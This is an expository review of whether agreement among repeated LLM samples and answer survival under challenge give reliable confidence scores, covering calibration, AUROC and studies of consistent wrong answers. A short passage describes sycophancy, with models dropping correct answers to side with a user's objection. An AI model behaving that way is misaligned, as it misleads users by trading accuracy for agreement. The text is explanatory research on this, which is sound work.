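# Do adversarial re-querying and self-consistency give reliable confidence in LLM judgments?

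## What would make a confidence score for an LLM's judgment reliable?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of writing and generates text in reply to a prompt. People ask LLMs factual questions and also use them as judges, to grade an answer, pick the better of two drafts or label a document. LLMs make mistakes in both roles, often in the same fluent tone they use when they are right. A confidence score is a number that should show how likely a particular answer or verdict is to be right, so that a reader can accept the high-scoring ones and check the others by hand.

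A user can get a confidence score in three ways using only the model's ordinary text output: asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree, challenging an answer to see whether the model keeps it, or collecting votes from several models or from one model playing several roles. Whether any of these scores is reliable depends on what "reliable" means. The word covers two properties, and a score can have one while entirely lacking the other.

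### Why the same question gets different answers

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The drawing goes by the name of sampling, and a setting called temperature (T) governs how much chance enters into it. If zᵢ is the raw score of token i, its probability is

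pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-service model with four possible next steps: look up the order (raw score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). The model looks up the order with probability 0.637 at temperature 1, 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and 0.453 at temperature 2. Over a thousand runs, about 87% would therefore agree on looking up the order at temperature 0.5, but only about 45% at temperature 2, even though the raw scores are the same.

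Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Each new token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so a single early difference can change the rest of the answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman on the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The texts differed because the servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Once the company's engineers removed that dependence,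 all 1,000 texts were identical. These differences have more text in which to build up when a reasoning model writes out long working before it answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding in early tokens can lead to divergent chains of thought and eventually affect accuracy.

Users of the newest models often cannot choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page allows only 1.0 or no value for that earlier model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that support for such parameters varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Repeated sampling still works when the temperature is fixed, but an experiment that tuned the temperature on an older model may not be repeatable on such a model.

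### Answers with a key and verdicts on quality

Some questions, such as sums and multiple-choice questions, have an answer key, so a tester can mark every answer right or wrong, though keys sometimes contain errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that a minority of items in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared ambiguous or mislabelled, so some of the "confident errors" in the results may be errors in the key.

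Judgments of quality have no answer key. If an LLM judge prefers one summary to another, the tester must first decide what would make that preference right, such as agreement with an expert or with the majority of a group of human raters. A score of 80% then means an 80% chance of matching that expert or majority, which is a narrower claim than an 80% chance of being right. If the raters split 60 to 40, even a judge that always sides with the majority will disagree with 40% of them.

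Models tend to show less variety than people do, which matters for any score built on agreement. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects findings of this kind, including that models answer nuanced survey questions about politics and morality with almost no variation. Near-unanimous samples on such a question may reflect a real consensus or may hide a division of opinion. Hu and colleagues also distinguish confidence, the probability that one specific answer is correct, from uncertainty, the spread over all possible answers. If a model answers "Canberra" in 60 of 100 samples, the other 40 answers might all be "Sydney" or might be forty different towns. Canberra's share is the same either way, but the uncertainty is much greater in the second case.

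### Calibration, discrimination and selective prediction

A score is calibrated if it matches frequencies: of the answers that score 80%, about 80% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

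ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is perfect, but the figure depends somewhat on the bins. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used ten bins of equal width plus one for scores of exactly 1. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy.

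Discrimination is the power to rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the level of the scores. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In plain terms it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, writes it as

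AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ is the score of a right answer and s⁻ that of a wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If every answer in a test is right, or every answer wrong, AUROC has no value, because there are no pairs to compare.

The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average of (s − y)², where s is the confidence score and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 results in a Brier score of 0.25.

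Selective prediction puts confidence scores to practical use by keeping the answers that score above a threshold and withholding the rest. Coverage is the share of answers kept, and risk is the share of kept answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold increases coverage. With a good score, risk starts low and rises only as doubtful answers are included.

If 90 of 100 answers are right, a method that scores every answer 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't identify the ten errors because every answer has the same score. A method that gives each right answer 0.6 and each wrong answer 0.4 separates them completely, although its scores are poorly calibrated.

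| Measure | Every answer scores 0.9 | Right answers 0.6, wrong answers 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (0 is perfect) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (0 is perfect) | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| AUROC (1 is perfect) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Errors left after keeping 90 answers | 9 on average | 0 |

The method that is useless for finding mistakes scores better on both ECE and the Brier score, so a table that reports only those two would lead a reader to choose the wrong method.

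Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. With some labelled examples, a tester can learn that a score of 0.6 in practice means "right" and 0.4 means "wrong", and relabel the scores accordingly. But relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if they all have the same score. Discrimination is therefore the first thing to look for in a new method. Calibration becomes necessary when a decision depends on the number itself, for instance when an organisation will act only on answers with at least a 95% chance of being right.

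A score that is calibrated on one set of questions may also not be calibrated on another. A method that always gives a confidence of 0.9 has an ECE of zero if 90% of its answers are right, but its ECE rises to 0.30 on harder questions where only 60% are right. Michael and colleagues found a milder form of this in a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap was widest on hard material, such as logic puzzles from the American law-school entrance test, while nearly all the models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. When the task was to guess a person's age at death to within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, against a true probability of 9.6%.

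A confidence score does not correct wrong answers, even when it ranks answers very well. In one of Sethi's tests, with the small model Qwen2.5-3B, a score based on rewording the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.990. A controller that used this score to decide when to replace an answer ended with exactly the same successes and failures as single, unchecked answers, but used 4.32 times as many model calls. Withholding answers also adds no correct ones, though it can lower the error rate among the answers kept.

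### Token probability, verbalized confidence and P(True)

Researchers had three signals to hand before turning to repeated questioning, and later experiments use them as the baseline.

Token probability is the most direct confidence score. The model computes a probability for each token it might write, so a tester can read off the probability of the answer it gave. This works best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated probabilities to lettered options. The result depended on the format, since replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

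Calibration also depended on training. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage that tunes a model towards replies people prefer, the same kind of model looked badly miscalibrated. Recomputing the probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three test sets. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, made the same kind of adjustment to Google's Gemma 3 12B on two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. A temperature of 3.3 gave an ECE of 0.09, a Brier score of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.88. For a two-way choice, the adjustment moves every score towards 0.5 without changing the order of the scores, so it can improve calibration but does not change AUROC.

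Free-text answers are harder to score because the model's probability is split among every wording of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Nobody can list all the wordings and add up their probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens. The user also needs access to the probabilities, which not every provider gives.

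Verbalized confidence, such as the 88% in the study by Michael and colleagues, avoids these difficulties because the user just asks the model to state a number. But that number is generated text, and it need not match how often the model gives the same answer across samples. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which a model was told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model repeated the figure correctly, but assigned quite different probabilities to heads and tails when producing flips.

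In P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues, the tester shows the model a question and an answer it proposed earlier, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the probability on the token for "True". This removes the wording problem, because the score depends on one letter however the answer was phrased. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to sit close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, markedly on short answers and less on long ones. Models of all sizes were better at sorting right from wrong among samples from smaller models, which suggests that a model's own mistakes are among the hardest for it to spot. This matters for every method in which a model reviews its own work.

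Ding compared these signals with agreement among samples on 50 GPQA questions, using gpt-4.1-mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, 0.31, against 0.21 for verbalized confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Verbalized confidence had the best risk-coverage curve, but the software could extract a stated number for only 39 of the 50 questions, so that comparison is biased in its favor. Averaging the signals' rankings gave the lowest ECE, 0.13, compared with 0.30 or more for each signal alone. With 50 questions, the margins of error are wide and the order could easily change. The small sample less easily explains why all three correlations are low, and Ding concludes that none of the signals is reliable by itself for deciding which answers to withhold. A new method would need only modest results to improve on them, at least on hard questions with a mid-sized model.

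### What each family of methods assumes

Self-consistency measures confidence by counting how often repeated samples agree, which assumes that right answers recur. This is plausible when a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, since errors should then scatter. But answers can recur for other reasons. In an example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o may say 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10, although 7 is no more correct than 4. On questions that do have a correct answer, a memorised shortcut or a preference for options in a certain position can make responses just as consistent.

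Polling a panel of models or personas relies on the voters making independent mistakes, which tend to cancel out when the votes are counted. This is the reasoning behind the jury theorem. But models trained on much of the same text may have learned the same misconceptions, and personas all run on the same model.

Adversarial re-querying means challenging a model's answer with doubt, contradiction or counter-arguments to see whether the model keeps it. It assumes that the model keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. If the model keeps 72 of the right answers and only 5 of the wrong ones, then 72 of the 77 remaining answers are right, about 94%, so a user can be more confident in an answer that survives. If the model instead drops half of the answers regardless of whether they are right, 40 right and 10 wrong ones remain. The share of right answers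 is still 80%, so survival gives the user no reason to be more confident.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user whether or not the user is right, pushes results towards that second case. Hu and colleagues describe the model as abandoning its own knowledge to agree with a false premise. A sycophantic model drops an answer, right or wrong, because the user seems unhappy with it, so the challenge measures deference. The results can even mislead if the answers the model drops most readily happen to be right.

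Persuadability is how readily a model changes its answer when it meets an argument, sound or unsound. The pressure comes from the argument itself, so it can work just as well when another program supplies the argument and no user has expressed a view. Some persuadability is desirable, since a model should correct a mistake when given a good argument against it. Adversarial re-querying breaks down when bad arguments succeed about as often as good ones. Whether an answer survives then depends on how skilfully it was challenged, and the model may abandon a right answer that is hard to defend or keep a wrong one that is easy to defend.

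The assumption also fails if a model changes its answers too rarely. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases on average when its earlier answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible, although seeing an answer again is no evidence that it is right. The same model also gave contrary advice more weight than supporting advice, so a model can be both too reluctant to change its answer and too sensitive to disagreement. If a model never changed its answers, all of them would survive, and survival would no more separate right answers from wrong ones than the score of 0.9 on all hundred answers does.

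## Does agreement among repeated samples predict a right answer?

Self-consistency is the easiest of the three methods to apply, since the user only has to repeat a question and count how often each answer appears. The count helps predict whether an answer is right, but how much it helps varies widely with the model and the kind of question, and models sometimes give the same wrong answer in every sample.

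### How a tester turns samples into a score

The tester sends one prompt K times in separate conversations, at a temperature above zero so that the answers can differ. Models usually write out some working first, so a program picks the final answer out of each text, such as an option letter or a number. The answer that occurs most often is the majority answer, even if it has fewer than half the votes, and the confidence score is its share:

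C = n_maj / K

If 34 of 50 samples end in "B", the majority answer is B and C is 0.68.

The lowest possible score depends on how many answers the question allows. An LLM judge that picks the better of two drafts can't score below 0.5, and random guessing among four options gives somewhat more than 0.25. If the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing gives a score close to zero. A score of 0.6 is therefore much stronger evidence of a real preference when there are 1,000 possible answers than when there are two. The score is also only an estimate. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time in the long run, ten samples will usually show a share between 30% and 90%, and fifty samples will usually show one between about 46% and 74%.

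When answers are free text, the software first groups the samples by meaning, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A common rule puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a small language model trained to recognise implication. The majority answer is the one shared by the largest group.

The groups also allow a second score, semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. It measures the spread over all the groups, where self-consistency looks only at the largest. If p(c|x) is the probability of group c for prompt x, the entropy over meanings is

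SE = −Σ_c p(c|x) log p(c|x)

Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples mean the same thing. The simplest version uses each group's share of the samples as its probability. In the Canberra example, where 60 of 100 samples agree, this version gives 0.67 (with natural logarithms) if the other 40 all say "Sydney" and 2.15 if they name forty different towns. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that averages over the N groups, SE ≈ −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(cᵢ|x).

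Wang and colleagues proposed majority voting in 2022 to raise the accuracy of models that reason step by step, on the premise that several lines of reasoning can lead to the right answer while mistakes lead to different wrong ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early result on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model went from 56.5% right with a single answer to 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. People later reused the size of the majority as a confidence score, for example to decide which answers to withhold or pass to a more expensive model. This is harder because a vote raises accuracy if it corrects more answers than it spoils, but a confidence score also has to be lower when the vote is wrong.

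### Ding's audit on hard questions

In July 2026, Ding published an audit of agreement in this second role. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per case at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions, and AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, all from 2025.

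Ding compared the agreement on each question with whether the majority answer was right. The rank correlation between the two was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, and ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The results on GPQA show what this means for someone who wants to accept high-scoring answers:

| Model and prompt | Average agreement | Majority answers right | Rank correlation | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
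|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most uniform answers but was no more accurate than mini. About half of the GPT-4.1 answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong. Asking mini to reason step by step reduced the errors among high-agreement answers, mostly because it made mini more accurate. Its effect on the correlation between agreement and accuracy was borderline.

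The course members wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 questions with fixed versions and a single prompt. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement (0.89 against 0.82), but both models were right 48% of the time. The difference in correlation was too small to distinguish from chance in this rerun. The firmer finding is that GPT-4.1's higher agreement did not come with higher accuracy.

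Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. Ding put the options of 48 GPQA questions into two new random orders and drew 50 samples for each. A model that chooses by content should keep the same majority answer when its letter changes, but this happened on only 35% of the questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though with so few questions the margins of error for mini overlap. Both models also chose "D" only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there. Testers can shuffle the options between samples so that a preference for a position shows up as disagreement. When an LLM judge compares two drafts, they can swap the order of the drafts for the same reason.

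A small check on Anthropic's Claude models gave mixed results. With ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of such high-agreement answers were wrong, and the correlation was 0.74, higher than any in the main audit. Ding could not control the temperature for these models, and the margins of error are wide.

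Agreement, verbalized confidence and P(True) were all weak signals of correctness on AIME, as they were on GPQA. The software could read a stated confidence for only 3 of 50 AIME problems, and P(True) had a correlation of 0.12 with correctness.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the stored samples, Ding stopped drawing once a consensus had formed. This took an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, and the share of wrong majority answers stayed at 60.3%. Further samples seldom change an early consensus, so they add little whether it is right or wrong.

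### Where agreement tracks accuracy more closely

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) report much better results in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They tested nine open reasoning models from the Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems and three sets of factual questions. Some models could not follow the format of the factual questions, which left 36 combinations of model and question set. For each question, they drew one answer, then 100 more, and counted how many of the 100 matched the first.

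Averaged over the 36 combinations, this score had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.655 for token probability and 0.635 for verbalized confidence. Its expected calibration error was 0.090, less than half that of either alternative. It was better calibrated on maths (0.037) than on factual questions (0.144).

Part of the contrast with Ding comes from the choice of measure. A rank correlation between varied scores and a right-or-wrong outcome cannot reach 1. If half of the answers are right and every score is different, even a perfect ranking gives only 0.87. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and put the AUROC of agreement between 0.61 and 0.85. The top of that range matches the average that Zollo and colleagues found, and the bottom is not far above chance.

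The format of the questions explains some of the rest. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, points out that multiple choice puts a ceiling on any confidence score a tester computes from a model's own output, because a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one. Suppose a model is right on a share a of the questions, each with 1/c options, so that c is the chance of a lucky guess. If it either has the answer or guesses at random, it has the answer on a share

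K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

and the best AUROC any such score can reach is K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a. Here K is a share of questions, no longer a number of samples. Google's Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA questions, where c is 0.25. By this formula it had the answer to only 18.1% of them, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. The ceiling is then 0.735, which puts the observed AUROC of 0.605 in a better light, though it still falls well short. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with open answers, agreement among eight samples from two Qwen3 models reached AUROCs between 0.918 and 0.956.

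Agreement seems most trustworthy for maths problems with open answers and least trustworthy for hard multiple-choice questions where a model often guesses.

### Calibrating with two answers per question

Drawing 100 samples for every question takes a lot of compute. Zollo and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer samples, Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC). It needs no answer key and, once the tester has set it up, only one answer per question. BASC pools results across questions because whether two answers to a single question match is weak evidence about that question, while the share of matches over hundreds of questions is a good estimate of how often answers of a certain kind recur.

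The tester starts with a few hundred sample questions and draws two independent answers to each. The first is the anchor, and the tester records B = 1 if the second matches it and B = 0 if it does not. Each anchor also gets some ready-made score U, such as its token probability. If S is the chance that a fresh sample would match the anchor, B is right about S on average, so that

E[B | U] = E[S | U]

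The tester then uses isotonic regression to convert the scores into match rates. This method sorts the anchors by U and merges neighbouring groups until the match rate never falls as U rises. If anchors with a token probability near 0.95 match their second answer 70% of the time, every later answer with that probability gets a confidence of 0.70. In a second version, BASC-L, the tester first trains a small model on the matches to predict agreement from the LLM's internal state, and uses that model's output as U.

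| Score, averaged over 36 combinations | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probability after BASC | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC-L, five answers per training question | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Same procedure as BASC-L, trained with an answer key | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

BASC cut the calibration error of token probability by about two thirds but, like any relabelling of scores, did not improve how the scores ranked answers. BASC-L ranked answers somewhat better. Neither version separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as real repeated sampling, so a user who mainly wants to find the errors still needs to draw the samples. A version that used a separate small model to read the answers did about as well as BASC-L, so the method can also work with models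 available only through a company's interface.

The method also has a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee covers agreement, not correctness. If Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence BASC reports, then

|E[Z | q] − q| ≤ |E[S | q] − q| + |E[Z − S | q]|

Using more sample questions shrinks the first term on the right. The second term is the gap between agreement and correctness, which can't be measured without an answer key, however many questions are used. The calibration also weakened when the questions changed. When Zollo and colleagues calibrated on one maths set and tested on the other, token probability had an ECE of 0.140 after BASC, worse than the 0.101 it had without any treatment.

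### Why the majority can settle on a wrong answer

For a given prompt, a model has some probability of giving each possible answer, and every sample is a draw from those probabilities. Drawing more samples averages out random variation, so the most common answer converges on the model's most probable one, but that answer can still be wrong.

Suppose a question has only two plausible answers, and the model gives the wrong one with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4.

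| Samples | Chance that the majority answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority vote over 101 samples will almost never be right. The agreement score will settle at 0.6, which does not indicate that the majority answer is wrong.

A right answer can also win the vote with low agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a model that gives the right answer only 30% of the time but whose errors scatter. If seven wrong answers have a probability of 10% each, a large vote picks the right one, with an agreement score of about 0.3. Across the two questions, the wrong answer would score higher (0.6) than the right one (0.3). The guide also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, but this holds only for questions where the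 right answer is the most probable.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well a model of independent votes explains real wrong majorities. For each question, they used some of the runs to estimate how often the LLM gave each answer, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. They compared the simulated wrong majorities with the real ones in the remaining runs. In five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement behind wrong majorities, so a fixed preference for a particular wrong answer on each question was enough to explain it.

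For the GPT-4.1 models in Ding's data, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The course members' different prompts may account for the rest, since different prompts can lead to different wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effect of the prompts from a real difference between the models, because the two sets of data came from different procedures.

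### How common self-consistent errors are

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 more samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all mean the same thing as that answer. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

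A larger model can be more accurate and still have errors that are harder to catch by resampling. Suppose a small model makes 40 errors and a larger one makes 15, and each repeats the same wrong answer across samples in 10 of those cases. Resampling could then expose at most 30 of the small model's errors and 5 of the larger model's.

Tan and colleagues also measured how well four kinds of detector separate errors from right answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both question sets.

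| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Of the three detectors that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary between samples and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. This follows almost from the definition, because semantic entropy measures variation. Self-consistent errors don't vary but right answers sometimes do, so it ranks those right answers as more doubtful than the errors. P(True)'s drop in performance on self-consistent errors doesn't follow from the definition, and suggests that a model also tends to endorse the errors it repeats. Adding a classifier that reads a second model's internal states improved the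 detection of self-consistent errors in every test, but users of commercial models don't have access to those states.

More recent models make such errors too. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional finance exams and calculation problems about company accounts. They mostly compared answers across altered versions of a prompt rather than repeated samples of the same prompt. The ten types of alteration included rewording the question, shuffling the options and translating the text, and a consistency score measured how far the answers stayed the same. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a score of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. One type of alteration reversed the meaning of the question, so repeating the answer was a mistake, but the pattern also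 held for the others.

Consistency was still informative, even though 60% of the errors were highly consistent. Of the answers with high consistency, 5.8% were wrong, compared with 34% of those with low consistency. Most errors fell in the high-consistency group because it held 90% of all answers. Keeping only that group would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, a worthwhile gain, but more than half of the errors would have remained. The share of errors that were highly consistent also differed by question type: it was 48% on the easier finance exam and 83% on the calculation problems. The calculation problems had open answers, so an open format does not guarantee that wrong answers will differ across samples.

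Reasoning changes the picture in two opposite ways. Althoubi used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, and so compared each model with itself. The measure was the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same wrong answer:

collision = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ the number that give wrong answer a. If four of five wrong samples agree, the result is 12/20, or 0.6. Turning reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 with the smaller model. The increase remained in nine out of nine comparisons restricted to problems on which both modes made errors.

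Reasoning also cut the share of problems that most samples got wrong from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918. A user of a reasoning model should therefore expect fewer wrong answers, but more agreement among the samples when an answer is wrong.

### What makes a model repeat a mistake

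One cause is the preference for certain positions that Ding found, which affects every sample in the same way. Another is the model's training. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, give the example of a question that asks whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. They propose that its training text linked the record label more strongly to Clapton, and that this link outweighs the condition that rules him out.

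Tong and colleagues trained three small models further on facts about 50 pairs of invented people and varied how often one of the facts appeared. The more often the fact appeared, the more a model's later answers leaned towards the person it belonged to. The measure of this leaning rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral 3, but only from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama 3.2. The experiment did not count repeated samples, but a link that training has built into a model is present each time the model answers, so it is a plausible source of recurring errors. Strong links were about as common behind right answers as behind wrong ones, so a strong link alone does not show that an answer is wrong.

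The wording of the prompt can have a similar effect. Simhi and colleagues selected questions that models with 7 to 27 billion parameters consistently answered correctly. When they put a short text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, the models got some of the questions wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these errors came with high certainty, meaning certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the sets of confident errors under two different introductory texts overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors, so the confident errors were not random.

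Repeating a prompt word for word also repeats any misleading phrase in it. Rewording the question between samples can expose errors caused by such a phrase, although many errors in the finance results persisted after rewording.

### When voting lowers accuracy

If the most probable answer is wrong, a vote does worse than a single sample, which has some chance of being right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, with 64 samples each from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. It still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

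Both results can be true because the losses are mostly small and some of the gains are large. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy by only 10 points, but if it is right 40% of the time and its errors are spread out, voting can raise its accuracy by 60 points. The share of questions on which voting lowers accuracy is also close to the share the vote gets wrong, which was 63% for Qwen and 69% for Llama, so the headline figures mostly reflect how hard GPQA is for small models. Voting does almost no harm on questions that a model mostly gets right. Althoubi found that it spoiled at most 0.2% of such problems in any test.

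Agreement among samples did not show where voting helps, so a user could not avoid the losses by voting only on questions with high agreement. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, just above the 25% expected from guessing and lower than in its group with the lowest agreement. Bahuguna also tried a rule that drew eight samples, accepted the majority answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always voting over 64. As in Ding's simulation, the rule reduced the number of samples, here by about a third, without improving the answers.

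Bahuguna does not explain this failure. Althoubi suggests that reasoning concentrates the errors, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident samples, using seven weighting methods based on signals such as token probability and answer length, with eight models on five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations was reliably better than a plain count of votes, and the weighted vote picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

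## How is a challenge turned into a confidence score?

Repeated sampling can't expose a mistake that a model makes in every sample. Adversarial re-querying might, because the challenge changes the prompt. How much a tester can infer from the model keeping its answer depends on how often it keeps right answers and how often it keeps wrong ones. The tester can measure those two rates only on questions with known answers.

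### From an answer to a number

The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question and record the answer, with its probability if the provider gives access to it.
2. Put m challenges to the model. They can follow one another in one conversation, or each can have a new conversation that contains only the question and the first answer.
3. After each challenge, read the model's answer again, or the probability it now gives to its first answer.
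4. Combine the readings into a score.

The simplest score is the share of challenges that the answer survived:

S = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[aⱼ = a₀]

Here a₀ is the first answer, aⱼ is the answer after challenge j, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. An answer that is unchanged after four of five challenges scores 0.8. With m challenges the score has only m + 1 possible values, so a single challenge sorts answers into two groups.

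A tester who can read probabilities can use the average drop instead:

D = p₀(a₀) − (1/m) Σⱼ pⱼ(a₀)

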